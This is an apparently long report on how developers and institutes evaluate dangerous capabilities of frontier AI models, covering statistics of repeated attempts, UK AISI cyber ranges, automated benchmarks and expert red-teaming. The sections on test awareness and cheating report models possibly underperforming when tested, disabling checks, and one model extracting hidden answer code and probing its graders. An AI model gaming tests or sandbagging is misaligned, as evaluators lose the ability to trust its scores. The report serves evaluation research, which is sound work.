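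An important weakness of METR's guidelines is that METR published them before it had carried out a full evaluation in this way or confirmed that its three kinds of failure behave as described. It called the recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". They also date from the time of GPT-4. The International Network still recommended the central practices in July 2026, including separate data for tuning, documented settings and close reading of transcripts. In its *Autonomy Evals Guide*, METR says much of the procedure also applies to threats that don't involve autonomous AI.

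### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The term (1 − *p*) is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power *k* gives the chance that all *k* attempts fail. With *p* = 2% and *k* = 100, that chance is about 13%, so the attacker has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A success rate that looks negligible in a test can therefore be high enough for an attacker with the patience and a little money to keep trying.

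Testers can easily miss such a model. If *p* = 2%, a tester who runs a task ten times has an 82% chance of seeing no successes. Ten failures in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as high as 26%. To show that the rate is below 2%, the tester would need 149 failures in a row.

Even that would not rule out success by an attacker who tries many times. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts stays below 5% only if the success rate per attempt is about 0.05% or lower, and a tester would need some 5,800 straight failures to establish that. Few developers will run a long and expensive task that often. When successes are rare, measuring partial progress is therefore more informative than counting complete successes, because a model that keeps reaching the second-to-last step is clearly close to completing the task.

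The formula assumes that *p* is the same for every attempt and that one attempt does not affect the next. This is often wrong:

- **Some tasks are always too hard.** A model might solve one task in fifty every time and the other forty-nine never. Its average success rate is 2%, but a hundred attempts at each task will still solve only one in fifty. Testers should therefore work out the chance for each task separately before averaging.
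- **The attacker learns.** Someone who studies each failure and adjusts the next attempt will do better than the formula predicts.
- **Failures have consequences.** A clumsy break-in can set off an alarm, after which the defenders lock accounts and repair the flaw. Later attempts then have a lower chance, or never take place.

Many attempts are also of little use unless the attacker can recognise the successful one. Someone breaking into a computer usually knows at once whether an attempt has worked, but someone with 100 different answers to a question about laboratory work may not know which is right, and checking each could take weeks. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* draws this distinction and recommends counting any success among many attempts (pass@n or pass@k) when that suits the threat model, as it does for coding. Otherwise, the tester can generate many answers but must then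 choose one, for example the most common.

### The UK institute's network range

UK AISI uses a test called The Last Ones to measure whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack alone. It is a cyber range, a practice network that testers can attack without harming anyone. The network imitates a company's, and the model has to try to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database.

To get there, the model has to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords and other credentials, move from one machine to another, and work out how unfamiliar software works. The designers grouped the full attack's 32 steps into nine milestones, which lets testers give credit for partial progress. UK AISI describes its ranges as more complex than its narrow cyber tasks, the longest of which would take a human expert about 12 hours.

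*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a fairly standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. It can use Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, and some additional cyber tools. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens. No model can process that much text at once, so the software condenses earlier parts as the run continues.

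In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, which earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had not done. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that Mythos finished in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. A chart in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* shows that both models completed about 22 of the 32 steps on average at the full budget. At that point, no model had completed the institute's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

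UK AISI published new results in May, after it had received a newer checkpoint of Mythos:

| Model | The Last Ones, first report | The Last Ones, May 2026 | Cooling Tower, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 (newer checkpoint) | 3 of 10 (newer checkpoint) |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |

With only ten runs, a model that finishes 3 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and one that finishes 6 could have a rate from about 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap so much that results from The Last Ones alone cannot prove the newer checkpoint is better. Cooling Tower provides stronger evidence, because no model had finished it before. UK AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can noticeably change its estimate of what frontier models can do. A developer's results from an early checkpoint may therefore not hold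 for the version it releases.

The institute also found that performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models, so its published success rates are not upper limits. If it had stopped at the 2.5 million tokens it allows for narrow tasks, it would have underestimated the models much more.

In other respects the range is easier than a real attack. The model starts with access to the network, which is small and undefended. Nobody monitors it, and the model is not penalised for actions that would trigger an alarm in a real company. With a success rate of 30%, the formula for repeated attempts gives a 97% chance of at least one success in ten tries, but only if nobody responds to the failed attempts. The results support the claim that these models can plan and carry out a long attack on a weakly protected network. They provide little evidence about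 attacks on well-defended networks, which UK AISI plans to investigate by building new ranges and adding active defences.

A search found no results for later models, such as GPT-6 Astra, on The Last Ones range. In its current form, the range may soon be too easy to test the strongest models usefully.

### Models that can tell they are being tested

All of this assumes that the model performs as well as it can. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, and might deliberately do badly. Developers and institutes now check for this evaluation awareness. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined how well four models could tell tests from real use, as well as their willingness to sabotage safety research. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that this model could often tell when it was being tested, even when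 it did not say so. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research cited Opus 4.6's awareness as one reason it could not assess the model properly. The International Network asks testers to report any awareness that a model expresses, but warns that a model may be aware without expressing it.

Awareness of being tested does not prove that a model is holding back, but it weakens a verdict of "not capable", which needs some evidence that the model performed as well as it could. One way to get such evidence is to check whether the evaluation team can uncover hidden abilities. A developer can train a model to hide its abilities unless it receives a password, then give it to the team without the password. If the team's methods restore the full score, they would probably also expose some real underperformance. METR recommends this check but does not require it. The check is not conclusive,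 because a model that has learned by itself to hide its abilities may do so differently from one trained to hide them.

### When to stop

A tester can always try another prompt, so nobody can prove that a model has no undiscovered abilities. This is mainly a problem when results are reassuring, because someone has to decide when the search has gone on long enough. Once a model has clearly crossed a threshold, the developer can stop probing and respond.

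In 2024, after about ten days of access to OpenAI's o1 models, METR could not put a confident upper limit on what the models could do. Small changes to the scaffolding had raised their performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

The simplest rule is a fixed budget. METR designed its example protocol for a small team to complete in about a month for a few million dollars. A developer can announce such a budget in advance, and others can check whether the developer kept to it. Using the same budget for every model also makes results comparable, which is why UK AISI keeps its low cap on narrow tasks. But the amount is somewhat arbitrary, and if it is much less than a likely attacker would spend, the result is weak evidence about the threat.

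Under a plateau rule, the tester stops when further work no longer improves the score. METR's version for elicitation is to continue until every major type of failure on the development tasks has been dealt with, or until the top five causes are fixed and new ones keep appearing. This adapts to the model better than a fixed budget does, but the tester may not reach a plateau, as on The Last Ones. A plateau can also be misleading, because a model that gains nothing from more tokens may still improve a lot with a better tool.

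METR has a separate rule for deciding how many runs to do. If a developer needs to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold, it should repeat the tasks until the whole 95% confidence interval is below that threshold, with a statistical correction for checking the results along the way. Otherwise, it should treat the model as above the threshold. This leaves the developer responsible for resolving the uncertainty, either by paying for more runs or by accepting the safeguards. But the rule only addresses random error, and more runs with a poor prompt won't show how the model performs with a better one.

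The best check on the quality of the search is a second team, which can find methods the first team overlooked. Extra runs by the first team cannot be relied on to do this. METR's test is whether another group could "rapidly and predictably" improve the score. The first team should declare that it knows of no easy way to do so, and ideally another team then tries. METR does not expect the first team to rule out a lucky discovery, such as one strategy in a hundred that works unusually well. A second team costs more, needs the same access, and may miss the same things if it shares the first team's habits.

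A developer can combine these rules by setting a minimum budget in advance, based on what the attackers in its threat model could afford, and continuing past it while the score is rising and still below the threshold. It could save the second team for results that are close to the threshold or that would allow a release. If the money runs out while the score is still rising, the developer can report only that the model did not succeed with that budget, not that it is incapable. The developer should then add a larger margin or treat the threshold as crossed.

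Readers can judge such a claim only if they know how hard the testers tried. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, another agency of the Commerce Department, proposed that developers report their red-teaming results to the government. In its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), METR asked that these results follow the guidance in AI 800-1. It also suggested that, for some of the tests it listed, developers state what scaffolding they used, how much time and how many attempts were allowed, and whether they had trained the model not to refuse harmful requests.

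## Automated risk evaluations and what they can show

Deep probing can take a skilled team a month and cost millions of dollars, so a developer cannot repeat it for every risk at every checkpoint. The developer instead relies for much of that work on automated risk evaluations, which are repeatable tests that software runs and scores. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers them most valuable as a baseline or screening tool, with people reviewing the results periodically.

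### Question sets, agent tasks and generated tests

Question sets are the easiest automated evaluations to run, and multiple-choice ones need almost no grading. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test using WMDP-Chem, a public question set that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of chemistry. The models did not have to write anything, because the software recorded as each model's answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it rated most probable as the next piece of text. This method avoids refusals and badly formatted replies, but it also prevents step-by-step reasoning, so it may understate what some models know. Scores ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. The developers acknowledge that the test does not assess whether a model would give hazardous help in conversation.

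Open-ended questions are closer to real misuse, but the free-text answers are harder to grade. Another language model often grades them using a rubric, which lists the criteria for each score.

In an agent task, the model gets tools and a goal, and software checks the outcome. The Last Ones, UK AISI's practice network, is an elaborate example. *CyberDualEval* (2026) uses smaller tasks drawn from 430 software vulnerabilities, with three phases for each: analysing the flaw, writing code that proves it exists, and writing a working exploit. For part of the set, software can run the model's code to see whether it works.

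The third kind uses models to write the test as well as score it. One model might write 5,000 harmful requests, the model under test answers them, and a grader scores the answers. A team of people would take far longer to write as many. But the requests may be rewordings of a few dozen ideas, and they may miss an idea that a chemist would have thought of.

A large number of test items can also hide thin coverage. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing chemical and biological risks, has separate pipelines for 3,773 knowledge questions, 298 scenario seeds and 200 harmful requests, because each relates to a different stage of misuse. About 92% of the knowledge questions cover general background science, and only three of the 200 harmful requests concern chemical warfare agents.

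The main advantage of automation is that a developer can run the same test on every checkpoint overnight and see what has changed since the last one. It can also cover many fields that it does not have the resources to probe in depth. The main drawback is that the test contains only what a person or model included when writing it. The International Network also warns that automating can push evaluators towards testing what a machine can easily score. For example, it is easy to check whether a model named the right reagent, but much harder to check whether its advice would have rescued a failed experiment.

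### Building an evaluation

The official guidance is new and partly unfinished. A search found no final version of NIST AI 800-2, a draft on benchmark practices. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST AI 800-3, on statistical methods, is a finished report from February 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) confirms that the International Network completed its best practice document in July 2026.

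The network's document refers readers to AI 800-2, a draft, for much of the detail. It is meant for outside evaluators who use existing tests, and it does not cover how to write new tests or interpret the results. A developer that needs a test for a new threat therefore has to work out some of the method itself.

The International Network asks evaluators to define precisely what a test measures and what it excludes. One example is "the share of failed synthesis steps for which the model finds the cause from a written description". It also asks them to measure the components of a skill separately. If a question requires both reading a graph and knowing some chemistry, evaluators cannot tell from a wrong answer which the model lacks.

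Experts write questions about the step where an attacker would get stuck. Other experts should then answer them without seeing the answer key, which exposes ambiguous questions and provides a human score to compare with the model's. For the WMDP-Chem benchmark, at least two experts from different organisations checked the questions. The developer should keep the final questions private.

A developer should calculate in advance how many questions an evaluation needs. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate and the model's true rate is 40%. The developer needs about 150 independent questions to have an 80% chance of showing, at the 95% confidence level, that the model is below the threshold. With 30 questions, it would usually fail to show this.

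The International Network says evaluators should compare an automated grader with human judgements on a representative sample. This matters most in technical fields. *SciHazard* (2026) argues that existing automated judges lack scientific expertise and rely on superficial features of the wording, so their scores differ greatly from the real risk. The paper also promotes its own scoring method, which creates a conflict of interest, but the problem is plausible because anyone who isn't a chemist could mistake a confident recipe with the wrong temperatures for a dangerous one.

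A single figure for agreement between the grader and the experts can be misleading. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 20 are dangerous. The grader catches 18 of those but also flags 49 of the 980 harmless ones. It agrees with the experts on almost 95% of the answers, yet it flags 6.7% as dangerous when only 2% are. A grader that called every answer harmless would agree with the experts 98% of the time but miss every dangerous answer.

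The developer should therefore measure two rates: *s*, the share of dangerous answers that the grader catches, and *f*, the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. It can then correct the result:

true rate ≈ (flagged rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, this gives (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 2%. To estimate *s* well, the experts need to see enough dangerous answers, but a random sample of 100 would contain only about two. They should read a larger share of the flagged answers, plus a random sample of the rest, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Both rates can change when a new model writes in a different style, so the developer has to repeat the check.

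**Evaluators should fix the settings**, including the temperature (how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words), the reasoning effort, the company whose servers run the model, and whether safeguards are on. The International Network says scoring should be the same for every model. Prompts can differ when the aim is to elicit each model's best performance. The network also considers it best practice to preregister a test, which means agreeing on the experiments and even a draft report before working with the model. This makes it harder to choose the most convenient analysis afterwards.

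Developers should run each question several times to measure how much the answers vary. A model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, even at a temperature of zero, partly because of how servers group requests. Developers should start with a small batch to catch bugs, then keep full records of the final run, including the grader's decisions.

### How much a score can prove

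Suppose a model fails all 30 tasks in a test. As with repeated attempts, the chance of *n* independent failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the true success rate. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 30 failures the bound is 9.5%, which means that a model with a higher success rate would fail all 30 attempts less than 5% of the time.

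| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to the three requests about chemical warfare agents in *FUSE*. A model that gave no harmful answers when tested once on each request could still give harmful answers to requests of that kind more than 60% of the time.

#### Related questions

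The formula assumes that trials are independent, but questions are often related. A test with 30 questions might have five on each of six laboratory procedures, and a model that doesn't understand a procedure will probably get all five wrong. The 30 questions then provide less information than 30 unrelated ones.

Statisticians allow for this with a design effect. If each family has *m* questions and the results within a family have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of questions is:

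*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With 30 questions in families of five and a correlation of 0.5 within each family, the effective number of independent questions is 10, and the upper bound rises from 9.5% to 26%. If the questions in each family always succeed or fail together, there are only six independent trials and the bound is 39%. The same problem affects *CyberDualEval*, whose 1,290 tasks come from 430 vulnerabilities. If the correlation between the three phases for each vulnerability were 0.5, those tasks would be equivalent to about 645 independent ones.

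If a model fails every task, the developer can't estimate the correlation because the results don't vary. The developer can instead use an estimate from earlier models that solved some of the tasks, or cautiously count each family as one trial. *FUSE* uses another common method, the cluster bootstrap, for its scores on the severity of harmful answers. The cluster bootstrap repeatedly draws whole families at random and measures how much the average changes. It fails when there are no successes, because every draw also contains none and the interval shrinks to zero width.

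#### These questions or all such questions

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all questions of that kind. Repeated runs reduce uncertainty about benchmark accuracy much more than about generalized accuracy. A risk evaluation usually needs generalized accuracy, because attackers will not restrict themselves to the test's questions.

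Suppose a test has 100 unrelated questions. The model has a 90% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly and a 10% chance on each of the others, so its true average is 50%. The 95% margins of error are then roughly as follows:

| What the developer wants to know | One run per question | Ten runs per question |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 100 questions | ±5.9 points | ±1.9 points |
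| Accuracy on all similar questions | ±9.8 points | ±8.1 points |

If a developer uses ten times as much computing power to repeat the same 100 questions, it gets a much more precise estimate of how the model performs on those questions, but hardly improves its estimate of how the model performs across the wider field. To improve the second estimate, it has to write new questions. A developer that runs 100 questions ten times and reports the margin of error for 1,000 independent trials is overstating its evidence.

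Keller and colleagues analysed 22 frontier models on three benchmarks with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate question difficulty and model ability together. The method often gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than a simple average, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

The method can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On the set involving simple tables, the models answered each question more consistently, but their scores varied more from one question to another. Separating these two kinds of variation can help a developer judge how much an attacker would gain from repeated attempts. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) also refers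 NIST to its researchers' findings on the reliability of AI agents.

### DualChem: judging a risk and acting on it

In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI. Experts selected its 600 questions, which cover topics including molecular design and synthesis, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests, but DualChem's questions are ambiguous. For example, someone who asks how to synthesise a protein might want to make something useful or something dangerous.

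Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. FedScoop gives no score for human chemists, so it is hard to tell how worrying 67% is.

The models' severity ratings for risky questions differed significantly from those of experts. The models usually answered a question even when they identified it as potentially dual-use. The researchers had expected models to decline more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, said they did not find that relationship. *CyberDualEval* similarly found that current models are not sensitive enough to the difference between low-risk and high-risk cybersecurity requests.

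A test has to measure both how a model rates the danger of a request and what it does when a user makes that request, because the rating does not establish the behaviour. The disagreement with experts is also a reason for developers to check a model's grades of chemical risk before relying on them. But answering a dual-use question is not necessarily a mistake, because most people who ask about protein synthesis have good reasons. Training a model to decline everything it labels dual-use would make it much less useful to chemists.

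Sehwag said the team also wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. A question set can show what information is available, but measuring uplift requires trials with people. NIST released a draft of its guidance on such trials, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment in November.

### Why a score can be wrong

#### Leaked questions

A model may have seen the test questions, or discussions of them, during training, in which case its score partly measures memory. In a risk evaluation, this tends to cause false alarms, but it can also hide a real change, because a model that already scores 90% from memory has little room to score higher. Max Fenkell, who heads policy at Scale, cited this problem as a reason for governments to have their own tests, and Scale has kept DualChem's data private.

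NIST has started a programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), that would withhold test data from developers entirely. Under the plan it set out on 24 July (NIST, 2026), data providers supply an unpublished dataset and a task, model providers submit models, and NIST runs the models on the data in its own closed environment. Participation is voluntary. NIST intends to publish the scores with measures of uncertainty, and eventually to offer hundreds of tests.

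At launch, AITE had three tests and results from one model. The tests cover quantum dots, genomic data and events in videos, according to NIST's *FAQs*, so the programme does not yet show much about dangerous capabilities. NIST also warns against expecting a model's results to carry over to new data and tasks. Still, the arrangement would suit risk evaluations, because the developer never sees the questions and outsiders can compare models on the same data. NIST plans to protect submissions as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive material that is not classified, so tests that depend on classified weapons data would have to be run elsewhere.

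#### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when strong models all score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, found that many tasks in dual-use biology benchmarks are no longer informative. Models' recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risks.

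An average over the whole test can hide gains on the hardest tasks. Suppose every recent model solves the same 160 of 200 tasks. Of the 40 harder ones, the previous model solved 10 and a new model solves 20. The total rises only from 85% to 90%, although the score on the tasks that matter has doubled. A developer should therefore report the hard tasks separately and add new ones before models solve them all.

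#### Faulty tasks

If the answer key is wrong for 10% of the questions, a model that knows every correct answer will score about 90%. A developer that set the threshold for dangerous capability at 92% could then wrongly conclude that the model was safe. The statistical methods in AI 800-3 can help find questions with wrong answers in the key. A question that strong models miss and weak ones get right is worth checking by hand.

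Human labels of difficulty are not a reliable guide to how hard a question is for a model. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between the question writers' difficulty labels and how hard the questions were for models. The labels may be wrong, or different questions may be hard for people and for models.

#### Cheating

An agent with tools can sometimes get a high score without doing the task. Hamin and Edelman at CAISI used an AI tool to search the centre's old test transcripts for such cases and published the results in late 2025. They distinguish solution contamination, in which the model finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't, from grader gaming, in which it exploits a flaw in the scoring.

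| Test | What some models did | Share of runs that succeeded by cheating (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Searched the internet for solutions | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Disabled checks in order to pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known software flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | 4.8% |

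The last figure is a share of all runs, not just successful ones. If models had succeeded in 20% of runs, cheating would account for about a quarter of the successes. Hamin and Edelman suggest reviewing transcripts, closing loopholes and stating clearly in the prompt what the model may not do. Clear rules also make the results easier to interpret. If the prompt doesn't forbid looking things up online, it is unclear whether a model that does so has cheated.

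METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how far cheating can distort a result. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its interim submissions to learn about the tests that would score it.

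| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Counting the runs as failures assumes that the model could not have done the tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that it could. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

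METR still concluded that the model was not at OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, but it relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but the automated test did not settle the question METR ran it to answer. A better remedy is to close the loopholes and run the affected tasks again. The original runs are also worth keeping, because a safety team needs to know if a model can extract hidden code and will break rules.

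### When a low score is enough, and when a high score needs follow-up

A low score can rule out a risk if the test covers a step the attack requires and is easier than the real attack. For example, a model that cannot exploit a known flaw on an undefended server is very unlikely to take over a well-defended network alone. A low score doesn't rule out the risk if the test is harder than the real attack or covers a step an attacker could skip.

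The developer also needs evidence from elicitation that the score is close to the best the model can do. The upper end of the confidence interval, plus the margin for later improvements, has to be below the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is a 20% success rate, and a model solves 6 of 60 tasks, or 10%. If the tasks are independent, the 95% upper bound on the model's true success rate is about 19%, just below the threshold before any safety margin is applied. If the tasks come in related families and provide only as much information as 30 independent tasks, the bound is about 24%. The developer then cannot rule the risk out and should write more tasks or start probing the model in depth.

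A high score on an easy test removes a reason for thinking the model safe, but it doesn't prove that the model could cause the harm, since real attacks involve obstacles that the test leaves out. Deeper testing should start when the upper end of the interval, with the margin added, reaches the threshold, when the score jumps between checkpoints, or when the model solves even one task that the developer thought was out of reach. The developer should immediately check for leaked questions and cheating, which may explain the result. Until it has an explanation, it should act as though the model had crossed the threshold, because being wrong for a few weeks usually just causes a delay.

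## What human experts contribute

Automated tests cannot show whether a beginner could follow a model's advice in a laboratory. NIST acknowledges this limit in AI 800-2, its draft on automated benchmarks. The trade publication Executive Gov reported that NIST considers benchmarks less effective when an evaluation is subjective, keeps changing or involves a person working with the system.

Developers often call the human part of the work "expert elicitation", but they use the phrase for three different jobs:

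- Probing: an expert works with the model and tries to get it to do something dangerous.
- Judging: an expert reads the model's answers and decides how accurate or dangerous they are.
- Estimating: an expert puts a number on a risk that nobody can measure directly.

These jobs need different skills. A virologist who is good at getting a model to reveal a laboratory trick may be bad at estimating probabilities. A developer that says only that it "consulted 20 experts" hasn't explained what they did. For GPT-6 Astra, the security firm Irregular probed the model's hacking abilities, while 14 outside experts answered a survey that helped OpenAI set its pass marks in biology. For the chemistry benchmark DualChem, experts judged how severe the risks were.

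None of this work shows directly what a non-expert could do with the model. To find that out, a developer has to run an uplift study, in which people attempt a task with and without the model.

### Probing the model

OpenAI has used outside testers since at least 2022, when it released the image generator DALL·E 2. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) described the company's method in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. OpenAI chose testers to suit the risks it was worried about, decided which versions of the model they would get, gave them instructions and a way to record results, and then turned their findings into evaluations. One of the paper's examples is a failure that few developers would have a test ready for: GPT-4o's voice mode sometimes imitated the user's voice unprompted.

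A campaign starts with recruitment, which should follow the threat model. If the threat model involves novices who get stuck on troubleshooting, the developer needs people who have trained beginners in a laboratory and know what beginners get wrong. It also needs someone good at prompting, because a scientist who rarely uses chatbots may give up after the first refusal.

Some risks call for different testers. In *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), its comments on NIST's second draft, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked NIST to give more prominence to accidents. It expects well-meaning users to cause a significant share of the harm, for example by following a model's instructions for a supposedly harmless substance that turns out to be toxic. To test for this, a developer could recruit working chemists to ask ordinary questions and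 check the answers for dangerous mistakes.

The briefing should cover the threat model, the version being tested, what counts as a finding, what the testers must not do, and whom to call if they discover something urgent. Showing earlier findings to only half the group can be useful, because those testers can build on them while the others are more likely to look somewhere new.

Testers need enough time to try an idea, study the failure and come back the next day. Six experts working 40 hours each would have enough time for this. Testers should also have whatever tools the attacker in the threat model would have, and a helpful-only model if they are testing capability.

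#### What to record

For each finding, the tester should save the full conversation, the model version and settings, the goal, and a severity rating with reasons. The tester should also record how much the expert contributed. Suppose a specialist tells the model that it has suggested the wrong temperature, an error a novice could not have caught. If the final answer is correct, the developer may credit the model with the specialist's knowledge. OpenAI avoided this problem when it tested Astra on a browser and an operating system, because its experts supervised the attacks without offering ideas.

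Testers should record unsuccessful approaches too, with the hours they spent on each, so that others can judge an empty report.

#### From a find to a repeatable test

The developer should first rerun the same prompt, perhaps 20 times. If the prompt works in 3 of those runs, the find is real but unreliable. The developer should then write variations with different wording, substances and settings, keep some of them private, and write a rubric for scoring the answers. Software can then run the set on every later checkpoint.

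Because the testers chose prompts that work, the score is useful mainly for comparing one version with the next.

If two teams search separately, the overlap between their finds gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 12 distinct problems, the other finds 10, and 4 are the same. The estimated total is:

12 × 10 / 4 = 30

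The teams have found 18 different problems between them, so about 12 remain. That estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the problems that are easier to find. If the overlap is small, the developer should keep searching.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledged that the approach has weaknesses. A campaign tests a model at one point in time, costs a lot, can expose testers to distressing material, and may produce dangerous information. As models improve, testers also need to know more to judge whether an answer is right.

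### Judging the answers

Developers often check an automated grader against expert ratings, which they treat as correct. This is reasonable only if the experts agree with each other, so at least two of them should rate the same answers independently.

Suppose two chemists each rate 100 answers as dangerous or harmless. Both call 8 dangerous and 80 harmless, and they disagree about the other 12, with each chemist flagging 6 that the other does not. They agree on 88% of the answers, which sounds good. But each of them calls 86% of the answers harmless, so they would often agree even if they were rating at random. The expected agreement by chance is:

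0.14² + 0.86² ≈ 76%

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76), or about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The chemists agreed on only 8 of the 20 answers that at least one of them called dangerous. An automated grader trained on one chemist's ratings would give noticeably different results from one trained on the other's.

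When experts disagree about how dangerous an answer is, the usual cause is a vague rubric. "Dangerous" could mean that the answer is correct, that it is detailed, that it is hard to find elsewhere, or that the subject is alarming. Rating these separately often shows where the experts disagree. Chemists, for example, might agree that an answer is accurate but disagree about whether a textbook contains the same information, which they can look up.

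Raters shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, since they may expect a newer one to be more dangerous. The developer can mix in answers from human experts and older models for comparison. A third expert can settle the remaining disagreements, but the developer should keep and report the original ratings, because readers who see only the settled ones will think the judgements were easier than they were.

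### Estimating a risk

Some decisions depend on quantities that no test of a model can measure, such as how many people would attempt an attack. Structured expert judgement is a formal method for collecting and combining experts' numerical estimates of them. It improves on an ordinary meeting, where the most senior or confident person can sway everyone else.

The Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, deals with this through anonymity. Experts usually give estimates in two or three rounds, and between rounds a facilitator circulates their estimates and reasons without names. Someone who has overlooked an important fact can change their mind without embarrassment. But the estimates may also converge because people don't like being outliers, so the facilitator should report the first round as well as the last.

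Delphi doesn't show whose estimates deserve more trust. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by their accuracy on questions with known answers. The experts have to answer without looking anything up. For each question, an expert gives a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain the true value about 90% of the time.

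#### Three experts, one number

Suppose a developer asks three experts to estimate the chance that a novice using its model could complete a certain laboratory procedure within three months. The developer has said in advance that it will add safeguards if the combined estimate is above 15%. The experts also answer ten questions with known answers.

| Expert | Estimate | True values inside the expert's ranges | Chance that a well-calibrated expert does this badly or worse | Weight |
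|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 4 of 10 | 0.015% | Almost 0 |
| B | 10% | 9 of 10 | 65% | 90% |
| C | 40% | 7 of 10 | 7% | 10% |

The fourth column comes from the binomial distribution, and dividing each figure by the column's total gives the weight. The combined estimate is then:

(0 × 2%) + (0.90 × 10%) + (0.10 × 40%) ≈ 13%

This example simplifies Cooke's method by assuming that the three experts' ranges are equally informative. The full method also gives credit for narrow ranges, because an expert who always answers "between 0% and 100%" would never be wrong but would provide no useful information.

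The simple average of the three estimates is 17%, above the developer's limit, while the median is 10%, below it. The developer therefore has to choose the rule for combining estimates before it sees them. The weighted estimate is also sensitive to single answers. If one more of B's ranges had missed the true value, B's weight would have fallen to 79% and the combined estimate would have risen to 16%. Ten questions are too few to justify giving one person 90% of the weight, so a developer should use more questions and report how the result changes when it leaves out each expert.

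#### What weighting cannot repair

Testing experts on questions with known answers is useful only if those questions resemble the one they will be asked to judge. An expert might be very accurate about past outbreaks but know little about how beginners use chatbots. Nobody has a track record of predicting AI-assisted biological attacks, because there are no past cases to test them on.

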